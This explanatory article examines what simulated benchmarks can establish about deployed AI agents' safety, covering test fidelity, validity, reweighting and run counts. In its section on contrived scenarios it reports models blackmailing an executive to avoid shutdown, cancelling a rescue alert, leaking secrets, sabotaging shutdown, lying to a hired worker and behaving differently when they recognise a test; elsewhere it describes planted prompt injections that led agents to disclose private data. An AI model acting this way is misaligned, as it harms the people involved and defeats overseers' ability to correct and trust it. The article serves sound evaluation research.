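# Simulated tests and the real-world safety of AI agents: what a benchmark result can and cannot establish

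## What a simulated safety test of an agent is

A simulated safety test of an AI agent is a trial in which the agent works through tasks in a constructed environment while testers count how often it does something unsafe. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take a series of actions through tools. It can search a mailbox, edit a file or pay a bill, while a plain chatbot only writes text. The number of agent safety tests has grown quickly. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method) for agent safety, only two of them from 2023. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. A company may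 use a low rate of unsafe actions in simulation to predict how its agent will behave with real customers and real money. The reliability of that prediction depends on which parts of the real setting the test replaced and what it used instead.

### Agent, policy and trajectory

A hypothetical office assistant can read an employee's mail and files, send messages and pay invoices. When asked to pay the month's supplier bills, it finds the invoices in the mailbox, compares them with the purchase records, pays them and emails a confirmation. The assistant's language model only turns text into more text. The *scaffold*, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions, does the rest. It combines mail and files into one input, reads the model's output and runs any tool the output names.

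*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) formalizes this loop. At step $t$, the scaffold holds a context $C_t$, which consists of the operator's standing rules, the user's request, the agent's earlier messages and actions, and whatever the environment has returned. A function $\Gamma$ turns the context into the model's input, $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, and the model produces an action, $u_t = \Pi(x_t)$, which is either a text reply or a tool call. If it is a tool call, a gate allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. If the call goes through, the environment $E$ returns an observation, the scaffold adds it to the context, and step $t+1$ begins.

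Zhao and colleagues reserve the word *policy* for $\Pi$, the model with its rule for choosing outputs. For questions of safety it makes more sense to count the scaffold in, since a new prompt can change the next action as surely as a new model can. A policy is then the rule, embodied in the model and its surrounding software, that turns what the agent has seen so far into its next action. (A company's written policy is a different thing.)

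A *trajectory* is the full record of one run: observations, any visible reasoning, actions and results. Because models usually sample their output at random, the same task can produce different trajectories, so testers repeat tasks. A *grader*, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether each trajectory counts as a failure. The *failure rate* is the share of runs in which the agent does what the test counts as unsafe. Usage of this term varies, which can mislead readers. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of tasks in which the agent got stuck before any danger arose, which is nearly the opposite.

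A simulated test keeps the policy and replaces $E$. Ideally, the model and scaffold are the ones the company will deploy. Stand-ins for the mailbox, the bank and the colleagues make up the *simulator*.

### Why testers use simulators

The first reason to simulate is to avoid harm. A filter can catch a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but as Li and colleagues point out, nobody can filter a file deletion, a sent email or a completed payment after the event. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran local copies of websites so that an agent could not post harmful content on a live platform. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gives the agent payments, mail and customer records in invented companies. Zhao and Lin deliberately left out a selected enforcement check, which no real finance department would agree to, so that a prohibited payment would succeed and the audit could count it.

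Simulation also saves time. According to Li and colleagues, ToolEmu, an early test system in which a language model simulates the tools, takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Human participants are slower still. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of agent evaluation, accepts their cost as a sensible reason for simulating users but disputes how well the simulated users behave.

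A simulated test can also be repeated from the same starting state, which is not possible in a live office. Zhao and Lin start every run from a reset state, so they can change one fact and hold the rest constant. In one experiment, they changed only the record of whether the requester had permission and kept the request, the tools and the irrelevant records fixed. Across six models, agents completed the task in 89.5% of runs when the record allowed it and took the prohibited action in 3.8% when it did not. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) also lists controlled comparisons and reproducible benchmarks among the benefits of simulated environments.

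Finally, a simulator lets testers study rare situations. OpenAI notes in an undated post on measuring alignment that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, and others too serious to risk there. A tester can write a rare case, such as a forged invoice that arrives the day after a genuine change of bank details, and run it a hundred times.

### From described scenarios to live systems

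Test environments differ in how much of $E$ they fake. The most artificial tests have no environment and only ask a question. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) reproduces an item from the test suite TrustLLM that casts the model as a babysitter and offers two actions, one of which exposes the child to something potentially lethal. The choice has no consequences. The paper sets a similar question beside a mock-up of what an office agent would receive, in which the one email that matters is mixed in with lunch plans, a fire-safety document and gossip about a rival's product.

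In a scripted environment, the agent can act, but designers have written the events and the material for the tool replies in advance. The 2024 benchmark AgentDojo, for example, simulates a mailbox, a calendar and a bank as Python objects in memory. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, many of which plant malicious instructions in data the agent will read. With emulated tools, a language model makes up the replies during the test. ToolEmu uses GPT-4 in this way to cover 311 tools that no one had to build.

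A sandbox runs real software in an isolated environment. In the sandbox used by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, agents get a Unix shell, a file system, a browser and local installations of GitLab (for code) and OwnCloud (for files), and they exchange messages with coworkers played by a language model. Replay starts from records of real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. For agent tasks, a second model simulates the tool responses, using a snapshot of the code repository and the recorded calls. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it has also done this with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

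Supervised use on live systems is at the far end of the range. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents working email accounts, a private Discord chat server and their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent, which managed a fictional owner's mail, refused an outsider's direct request for the social security number in an email, but disclosed the number, the bank account and medical details when the same outsider asked for the whole email. The study aimed to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur. LivePI falls just short of live use. Zhao and colleagues connected an agent to a real Gmail test account, chat services and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, then planted the hostile messages themselves.

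| Environment | Example | What is real | What is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described scenario | TrustLLM | The model | The situation, the options and their consequences |
| Scripted environment | AgentDojo | The model and its tool calls | The mailbox, calendar and bank, with all their contents |
| Emulated tools | ToolEmu | The model and its tool calls | Every tool and every reply |
| Sandbox | Vijayvargiya and colleagues | The shell, files, browser and web applications | The tasks, documents and coworkers |
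| Replayed tasks | OpenAI | The request and the history up to the cut | The tool replies after the cut |
| Supervised live use | Shapira and colleagues | The mail accounts, chat server, machines and people | One agent's owner and his personal data |

The order is approximate, because which test is closer to deployment depends on the failure in question. A sandbox has real software and invented work, while a replayed agent task has real work and invented software replies. A sandbox can therefore reproduce an office assistant's failure when a payment service times out halfway, but replay is more likely to reproduce a failure caused by employees' vague requests.

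Readers also can't learn much from a benchmark's label about what is real in it. Li and colleagues class 34 of their 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, four as containerised (real tools in isolated software containers), one as live and one as emulated, but their "sandboxed" category includes benchmarks with synthetic tools. They class AgentDojo as containerised, while Zhao and Lin, going by AgentDojo's abstract and documentation, enter "nothing" in the column for what is real in it. Readers therefore have to check separately whether the tools, data, users and consequences were real.

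### Internal, construct and external validity

Researchers who study measurement separate several ways in which a number can be wrong, and three of them matter here.

A test has *internal validity* if its result correctly describes what the agent did in the test, without errors caused by the grader or the set-up. Zhao and Lin checked their own grader against 284 constructed cases that its developer had not seen. The first version scored 178 correctly. It did worst when an agent finished its legitimate task and then did something it should not have done. It scored 4 of 47 such cases correctly, so an agent that paid the right invoice and then overstepped would very often have received the wrong score. A revised version scored 266 of the 284 cases correctly but still missed 12 of 170 harmful cases.

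*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In the sandbox of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, agents failed in roughly 35–49% of tasks before they reached anything dangerous, typically because they could not navigate a website, log in or use a tool correctly. A check on the final state of the files would pass all of those runs as safe, even though they give no evidence that the agent would have held back from a harmful action. The researchers therefore computed their unsafe rates only over runs that reached the risky point. Li and colleagues quote a phrase for the general problem, "security by incompetence", from WASP, a test of web agents against planted instructions. A more capable model may lose this kind of security. Questionnaires have a different problem, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young: a model's answer about a hypothetical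 case is evidence about its answers, and treating it as evidence about what an agent built on that model would do requires a strong further assumption.

A test can pass on both counts and still lack *external validity*, meaning that its result may not hold outside the conditions that produced it. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is meant to measure) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test understated the production rate. The comparison between models held up better, since those that scored well on the test also tended to do well in production. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed matched smart-home scenarios on physical devices and checked the results with independent measurements. Within a single run, task completion, the state the system reported, the observable effect and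 the settled outcome could all disagree with one another. A simulator that models only the reported state cannot detect these differences.

The boundaries between these kinds of validity depend on the claim being made. Kirgis and colleagues use "internal validity" for the whole step from a score to the ability behind it, which includes much of what is called construct validity here. In one of their examples, a limit on text length cuts an agent off partway through a cyberattack exercise. If the exercise is meant to measure the agent's general skill, the limit spoils the measurement itself. If it is meant to measure the agent under that limit, the measurement is fine, and a problem arises only when someone applies the result to an agent with a higher limit.

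### From "0 in 1,000" to "safe to deploy"

The office assistant's developer writes 200 simulated scenarios in which private information could leak. In one, a colleague from another department asks for the salary file; in another, a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox. The developer runs each scenario five times, and the grader finds no unauthorised disclosure in the 1,000 runs. The company plans to use the assistant for 50,000 tasks a day, or roughly 1,000 every half hour around the clock. A release memo cites the test and concludes that the assistant is safe to deploy.

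Kirgis and colleagues describe this kind of inference as a chain from score to capability, to real-world usefulness, to safe deployment. Zhao and Lin decline to take the last step for their own benchmark, writing, "Benchmark rates are not production risk estimates." For the office assistant, the memo's conclusion holds only if each of the following is true.

1. The grader was right. No recorded disclosure means no disclosure through any channel open to the assistant, attachments and shared links included.
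2. The assistant had the chance to fail. In each scenario it reached the point where it could have leaked something, and did not merely get lost on the way.
3. The underlying rate on these scenarios is low enough. Zero failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a rate above zero, and five runs of one scenario are not five separate scenarios. A rate of one in 10,000 across the deployed workload would mean about five disclosures a day.
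4. The 200 scenarios stand in fairly for the *deployment distribution*, the mix of tasks, users, data and conditions the assistant will meet in real use, including people who set out to trick it.
5. The simulator had enough *fidelity*: its mailboxes, files and colleagues responded as the real ones would, at least where the response affects whether the assistant leaks.
6. The model behaved as it would have outside a test. If it showed *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognised the test, whether or not it said so, its conduct may have been different for that reason.
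7. The company deploys the policy it tested, with the same model, prompts, tools and permissions, and tests again when one of them changes.
8. Unauthorised disclosure is the harm that matters. The assistant can also pay a forged invoice or send a message that commits the company to something, and a test that counts only leaks would score both as successes. Someone also has to have decided what rate of each harm is acceptable at 50,000 tasks a day.

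## When a simulated result carries over to deployment

The table lists, from weakest to strongest, five conclusions that the office assistant's developer could draw from one set of test runs. Most are far more modest than "safe to deploy".

| Claim | Office assistant example | What it needs beyond the score |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can happen | The assistant can forward an inbox to an outsider | A trajectory that contains the failure, and a record of the conditions that produced it |
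| Policy A fails less than policy B in this simulator | The new prompt leaks less than the old one | The same tasks, tools and grader for both, and enough runs to rule out chance |
| The failure rate in this simulator is x | The assistant leaks in 0.2% of test runs | An accurate grader, enough runs, and a description of the tasks and settings |
| The rate in deployment is about x | The assistant leaks in 0.2% of employees' tasks | The real mix of tasks, faithful tools and users, and a model that acts the same outside a test |
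| Severe failure will not occur in deployment | The assistant will never send payroll data outside the company | A reason to expect no such failure even in situations nobody tested |

Evidence that a failure can happen is the easiest to get. Kirgis and colleagues note that an analyst who searches logs for failures such as a deleted database may need only a few confirmed incidents, and should mainly guard against missing some. Comparing two policies takes more runs, but the comparison can still be valid in a flawed simulator if the flaw affects both policies about equally. That may be why OpenAI's comparisons between models were more reliable than its absolute rates.

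A rate measured in a simulator is specific to that simulator and its grader. In *Position*, a critique of research on deception and scheming in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) say such a claim should state the setting, the evaluator and the rate at which the behaviour occurs. When they re-scored the same model responses with different judge models and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

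No number of test runs can establish that a severe failure will never occur. That claim also needs a reason why the failure can't happen. For the assistant, the reason might be a bank limit that rejects any payment above a set amount, whatever the model requests. Gupta and colleagues likewise reserve their most demanding kind of evidence, experiments that intervene on a suspected cause and rule out rival explanations, for high-reliability safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting). But establishing a stronger one of the five claims doesn't always establish the weaker ones. A company with the bank limit could rule out a ruinous payment and still not know how often the assistant pays small invoices twice.

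### How the mix of situations changes the rate

A deployed agent meets some situations thousands of times a day and others once a year. Its expected harm per task is a sum over situations:

$$R=\sum_s p(s)\,f(s)\,c(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of deployed tasks that fall in situation $s$, $f(s)$ is the agent's failure rate there, and $c(s)$ is the average severity of such a failure. Without $c(s)$, the sum gives the deployed failure rate. A benchmark usually estimates only $f$, averaged over the mix of situations its designers chose. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% used pass–fail proportions as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

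Suppose the office assistant's true failure rates are 0.1% on routine tasks, 2% on ambiguous ones (for example, when an invoice matches two purchase orders) and 20% on hostile ones, where someone is trying to trick it. The developer tests equal numbers of each.

| Situation | True failure rate | Share of test | Share of deployment | Contribution to the deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1% | one third | 95% | 0.095% |
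| Ambiguous | 2% | one third | 4% | 0.080% |
| Hostile | 20% | one third | 1% | 0.200% |
| Overall rate | | 7.4% | 0.375% | |

The failure rate in the test is about twenty times the deployed rate, although the assistant behaves identically in both settings. At 50,000 tasks a day, the deployed rate of 0.375% produces about 188 failures, 100 of them from the 500 hostile tasks. If failures are also weighted by severity, with a routine failure counting as 1 unit of harm, an ambiguous one as 5 and a hostile one as 100, hostile tasks account for about 98% of the expected harm.

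The mix of tasks can even reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose a rival policy fails in 0.5% of routine tasks, 2% of ambiguous ones and 10% of hostile ones. In the equal-shares test it fails less often than the original, at 4.2% against 7.4%. In deployment it fails more often, at 0.655% against 0.375%, because it is weaker on the routine tasks that make up nearly all the work. Weighting failures by severity again puts the rival ahead, at about 0.11 units of harm per task against 0.20. So a company can't choose between the two policies until it has decided how bad each kind of failure is.

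A developer who knows the deployment mix can correct for it by reweighting. Each test run gets the weight

$$w(s)=\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(s)}{p_{\text{test}}(s)}$$

In the example, a routine run counts 2.85 times, an ambiguous run 0.12 times and a hostile run 0.03 times, and the weighted average is 0.375%. Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to a chatbot. For each type of harmful request, they multiply the share that Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse in a benchmark by the frequency of that type in the WildChat conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, roughly twice as many. Hateful or toxic requests are also more common, so the estimated exposure to them is about six times as high.

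This correction works only if the failure rate within each category is the same in the test as in use. If every hostile test case is a crude planted instruction, but real attackers write convincing emails posing as a supplier, the failure rate for hostile cases will differ between the test and use, and reweighting the categories can't correct for that.

Reweighting also cannot correct for a situation that the test never sampled. If one percentage point of the deployment mix moves from routine tasks to an untested situation, such as two managers giving the assistant contradictory orders, and the assistant fails there half the time, the deployed rate rises from 0.375% to about 0.87%. More than half of all failures then come from the untested situation. Its weight would be its share of deployment, 0.01, divided by its share of the test, which is zero. A developer who knows how common the situation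 is, but not how the assistant handles it, can conclude only that the overall rate lies between 0.374% (if the assistant never fails there) and 1.374% (if it always does). Narrowing that range requires testing the assistant in that situation.

### How small simulator errors build up

Even with the right mix of tasks, a simulator can go wrong once a task is under way. Imagine that the same policy starts the same task in the simulator and in reality, with the same random draws behind its choices. As long as both environments have returned the same observations, the agent has the same context and takes the same action. Let $e$ be the largest chance, at any step and after any shared history, that the simulator's next observation differs from the real one. (Real tool replies also vary at random, so strictly $e$ is a bound on the total variation distance between the two sets of possible replies: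 the chance of a mismatch when one pairs them up as closely as possible.)

The two runs then stay identical for one step with probability at least $1-e$, and for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. While they stay identical, either both fail or neither does. The failure rates can therefore differ by no more than the chance of a mismatch somewhere along the way:

$$|f_{\text{real}}-f_{\text{sim}}|\le 1-(1-e)^H$$

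For $e$ = 1% and $H$ = 50, the right-hand side is just over 39 percentage points. In principle, a simulator that is right 99% of the time at each step could yield a failure rate of 0.375% for an agent that fails in nearly 40% of real runs. To guarantee an error below one percentage point over 50 steps, the simulator would have to be wrong in no more than about one step in 5,000.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a well-known result of this kind, the simulation lemma. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) for a learner that plans inside its own estimated model of the world. If the model's transition probabilities and rewards are close enough to the true ones, a policy earns nearly the same total reward in the model as in the world. Longer horizons require a closer match. The lemma covers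 total reward rather than the single bad event in the bound above, but errors compound over steps in both.

Both are worst-case results, because the bound allows for every mismatch turning a safe run into an unsafe one, or the reverse. Many mismatches, such as a different timestamp on a calendar entry, change nothing. If only one mismatch in twenty could affect what the agent does next, $e$ effectively falls to 0.05% and the bound to about 2.5 points, which is still more than six times the assistant's deployed failure rate.

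A simulator can also be bad even if it is accurate on average. The bound uses the largest mismatch over all histories, and the agent's own actions help determine which histories occur. For example, a simulated bank might reproduce 99% of the real bank's replies but get wrong the timeouts after which an agent pays twice. Testers don't need to rely on the bound where they can measure the gap directly, as robotics researchers do when they run the same controller in simulation and on the real robot.

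### Which differences a correction can remove

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have studied when a causal result from one setting holds in another, a property they call transportability. In one example from their *External Validity* (2014), a policymaker wants to apply the result of a Los Angeles trial in New York, where the age distribution is different. They draw a diagram of which variables influence which, and mark every variable that arises differently in the two cities. If age is the only marked variable, the effect within each age group carries over, and the analyst averages those effects, weighting each by the group's share of New York's population.

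For an agent, with $\pi$ as the policy, the same reasoning gives

$$P_{\text{deploy}}(\text{fail}\mid do(\pi))=\sum_s P_{\text{test}}(\text{fail}\mid do(\pi),s)\;p_{\text{deploy}}(s)$$

where $do(\pi)$ means that someone sets the policy, as an experimenter would, and does not just observe which policy is in use. This is the reweighting formula again, but the diagram supplies its condition. Within a given situation $s$, nothing that differs between the test and deployment may still influence whether the agent fails.

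An unfaithful tool violates that condition because it changes what happens within a situation. A model that acts differently when it recognises a test also violates it. Weighting by situation removes neither problem, but a finer analysis sometimes can. Suppose the simulated payment service times out less often than the real one but is otherwise identical, and the agent's behaviour doesn't affect how often timeouts occur. The testers can then estimate the agent's failure rate with and without a timeout and weight the two rates by the real frequency of timeouts. If they don't know what differs, or if the difference directly changes how the agent behaves, they need data from deployment.

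The method also depends on an accurate diagram. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both settings, and test data alone cannot confirm that.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

The claim that a failure can happen requires much less than this, yet researchers dispute even that when the test scenario looks like fiction. Much of the dispute concerns Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch and colleagues. In its main scenario, an AI agent learns from company email that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the agent shut down. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The software developer Simon Willison describes a harsher scenario in which the executive is trapped in a server room with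 lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Anthropic itself called that set-up "extremely contrived".

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare such research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which enthusiastic researchers collected striking anecdotes and unknowingly cued the animals. They separate *capability*, what a system can do, from *propensity*, its tendency to do it. On their reading, the blackmail study shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but reveals little about their propensity for it or how common it would be in the real world, because the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They liken the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how he behaves off stage.

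Summerfield and colleagues also want better controls. In some shutdown experiments, a model is instructed both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and it does not consistently follow either instruction. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story, in which the model is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. If its behavior is also inconsistent there, much of the alarm about the shutdown results comes from the shutdown story.

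None of this refutes a claim that a behaviour is possible, but researchers who make that claim must state exactly what happened. In a widely told story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports from the transcripts that the researchers had instructed the model to hire a human, told it that it had a TaskRabbit account, supplied a false name and dealt with the site on its behalf. The model did produce the lie, so the episode shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone during an assigned task, but not that it could come up with the plan to hire him. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about a study in which models sabotaged their own shutdown. A follow-up traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions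 and the incentive to finish the task, so the original study had not established self-preservation as the cause.

Defenders of contrived tests mostly accept that such tests do not measure prevalence. A red team, whose job is to find failures, tries to refute a universal claim such as "this model never blackmails anyone", and one clean counterexample is enough. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the point is to learn which framings bring out a behaviour, whether or not it is typical. It proposes roughly estimating how likely the behaviour is in practice by timing how long people take to elicit it. The commentator thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, gives a lot of weight to the fact that the prompts worked unmodified on other companies' models, which makes the behaviour less likely to be a quirk of one model. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the study, finds it very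 scary that a model would act to stay online with no higher goal at stake.

Another reply, made in *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations*, is that real use includes many bizarre set-ups because of common prompting habits, odd scaffold choices and bugs. The role-play objection is also much weaker once an agent has real permissions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is sceptical of claims that AI has a will to survive, told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

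The risk sum helps clarify the dispute, because a contrived test estimates $f(s)$ for one peculiar situation but leaves $p(s)$ unknown. A 96% failure rate adds nothing to deployed risk if nothing like that situation ever arises, but if something close enough arises in one task in a million, an assistant that handles 50,000 tasks a day will meet it about every 20 days. A contrived failure shows that the policy is capable of the act. Claiming that it can happen in deployment requires a further argument that real inputs will share the features that triggered it. The essay on unhinged configurations makes that argument plausible in general but doesn't estimate how often any particular case occurs.

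Gupta and colleagues accept this sort of evidence as grounds for monitoring, follow-up studies and disclosure. To justify restricting deployment, they would look for a harmful effect that persists across reasonable variations in a plausible setting. They agree that the danger of catastrophe can justify acting before the evidence is settled, but they object to describing unsettled evidence as settled.

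Later replications found that the rates depend heavily on the model and the prompt. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* ran the blackmail scenario on seven smaller models. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, while three models never did. The sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, reports that three permissive lines in the system prompt raised Ministral 8B's blackmail rate from 18% to 68%.

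The sequel covered 22 models and added the espionage and lethal scenarios, with up to five sets of instructions and 100 runs in each condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in 0–1% of runs in every condition tested, including one in which they were told in the prompt that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs, leaked documents in 98% and cancelled the rescue in all 100. A model's result in one scenario also did not predict its result in another. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed the executive but leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

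These results are good evidence that the later Claude and GPT models fail less than their predecessors in these scenarios. They are much weaker evidence about deployment, partly because Sonnet 4.6 explicitly identified the blackmail scenario as a test and because the scenarios had been public for some time. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a prompting method for ethical reasoning, reran the espionage and blackmail scenarios. Every model clearly refused to commit espionage, and many blackmail runs hit the length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

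*SchemeArena* (2026) tries to make artificial scenarios more believable. A language model rated 200 of them for realism on 14 criteria, and the average was 3.21 on a scale from 1 to 4. The ratings cover whether a task is feasible and fits real-world norms, not how often people will give an agent such a task. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that experiments cannot establish prevalence and proposes monitoring real incidents to measure it.

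## How many runs and how accurate a grader a failure rate needs

The office assistant's developer counted no leaks in 1,000 simulated runs. Even if the scenarios matched deployment perfectly, the assistant could leak at a rate the company would find unacceptable, because a rare failure may by chance not occur in 1,000 runs, and the grader may miss one that does. Standard statistical methods can quantify both problems.

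### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the assistant leaks with probability $p$ in each run, independently of every other run. The chance that all $n$ runs pass is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below $3/n$, since that probability also depends on which rates seemed plausible before the test.

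For 1,000 runs the limit is 0.3%, so the developer's result is compatible with 150 leaks a day over 50,000 tasks. Many benchmarks are far smaller. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has 41 tasks, each with one feature that could lead an agent into misconduct. Every model committed at least one violation, but even a model with none after a single run of each task could still have had a true violation rate as high as 7%.

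To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, or one leak every two days at this company, the developer needs about 300,000 runs without a failure, which is six days of the planned workload. In general, showing less than one failure in a given period of use requires simulating about three times that period without a failure. To show less than one leak a year, the developer would need about 55 million runs without a leak.

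A good agent can also fail such a test by bad luck. If the assistant's true rate were 1 in 300,000, three times better than the target, it would still have about a 63% chance of leaking at least once in 300,000 runs. With one failure, the upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would need roughly 474,000 runs in all to support the same claim. Changing the prompt and rerunning the same scenarios until they pass does not solve the problem, because the prompt has then been fitted to those scenarios and passing them is weak evidence of how the assistant would behave in others.

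### Repeated runs and shared worlds

The rule of three treats every run as a fresh draw, but the developer ran 200 scenarios five times each. Runs of one scenario share the same email, the same files and the same requester, and if the assistant handles them safely once, it will probably do so again. Let $m$ be the number of runs per scenario and $r$ the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. The variance of the measured failure rate is

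$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr]$$

which is what a smaller number of independent runs would give:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With $m=5$ and $r=0.5$, the 1,000 runs count as about 333, and the upper limit triples.

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective number of runs | Upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
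| 0.2 | 556 | 0.54% | 270 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 0.9% | 450 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% | 750 |

Using the effective number in the rule of three is an approximation, except in the first and last rows. A bigger problem is that a clean record gives no information about $r$, because all the outcomes are the same. The developer can estimate $r$ from an earlier version of the assistant that did leak or, to be cautious, count only the 200 scenarios.

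Failure probabilities can differ enormously between inputs that look alike. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had drawn at least one. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for one of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A developer estimating an overall failure rate should therefore usually spend a fixed budget on new scenarios rather than on reruns of old ones. Reruns are useful for measuring the risk of one particular scenario.

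Runs can also interfere with each other directly. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) examines what benchmark documents specify about resetting the environment and keeping runs separate. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, runs each task in its own software container and sets a time limit on the tests, but its documents don't state whether every process left over from a run has ended before grading begins. In the office simulator, a forwarding rule left over from one run could leak information in later runs, so a single mistake could be recorded as several leaks.

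An extreme case of dependence comes from a 2026 simulation by Emergence, a startup that builds agents and the software to coordinate them. According to the trade publication Verdict, the company set up five simulated worlds of ten agents each and let them run for 15 days under rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth mixed them. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 recorded crimes and were all dead within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash agents set 111 fires and had 507 physical conflicts, while the Claude Sonnet 4.6 world had no recorded violence.

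The hundreds of events in the Grok world all came from one run. Its agents lived together and reacted to one another, so an early crime may have set off many later ones. The sample size for how such a world tends to turn out is therefore one, and the events inside it cannot show how different a second Grok world would have been. The mixed world gives some reason to expect large differences, since Claude agents committed theft and intimidation there after behaving well among themselves. Emergence's chief executive concludes that no amount of model-level guardrails will keep such systems predictable over time, and argues for a separate safety layer based on formal verification. Five runs of the company's own simulation are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Ten runs of each world would at least have shown whether the models differed by more than chance.

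### The older results on the limits of testing

Software engineers faced this arithmetic long before AI agents existed. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini discussed it in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), when designers of aircraft control software were aiming for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

Their argument includes a useful rule of thumb. Suppose that before testing, an engineer considers every failure rate equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another $s$ hours is

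$$P(\text{no failure in the next } s \text{ hours})=\frac{t}{t+s}$$

Setting $s=t$ gives one half, so a clean record justifies only even odds that the system will run cleanly for the same length of time again. The office assistant's 1,000 clean runs would give even odds of completing its next 1,000 tasks without a failure, and the company expects to finish that many in half an hour. An engineer with good independent reasons to expect a low rate could start from a more favourable assumption, but much of the confidence would then come from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such reasons, including experience with similar systems, independently written versions of the same program and formal proof, and found that none could support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

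Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car did at least as well, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death, which again follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

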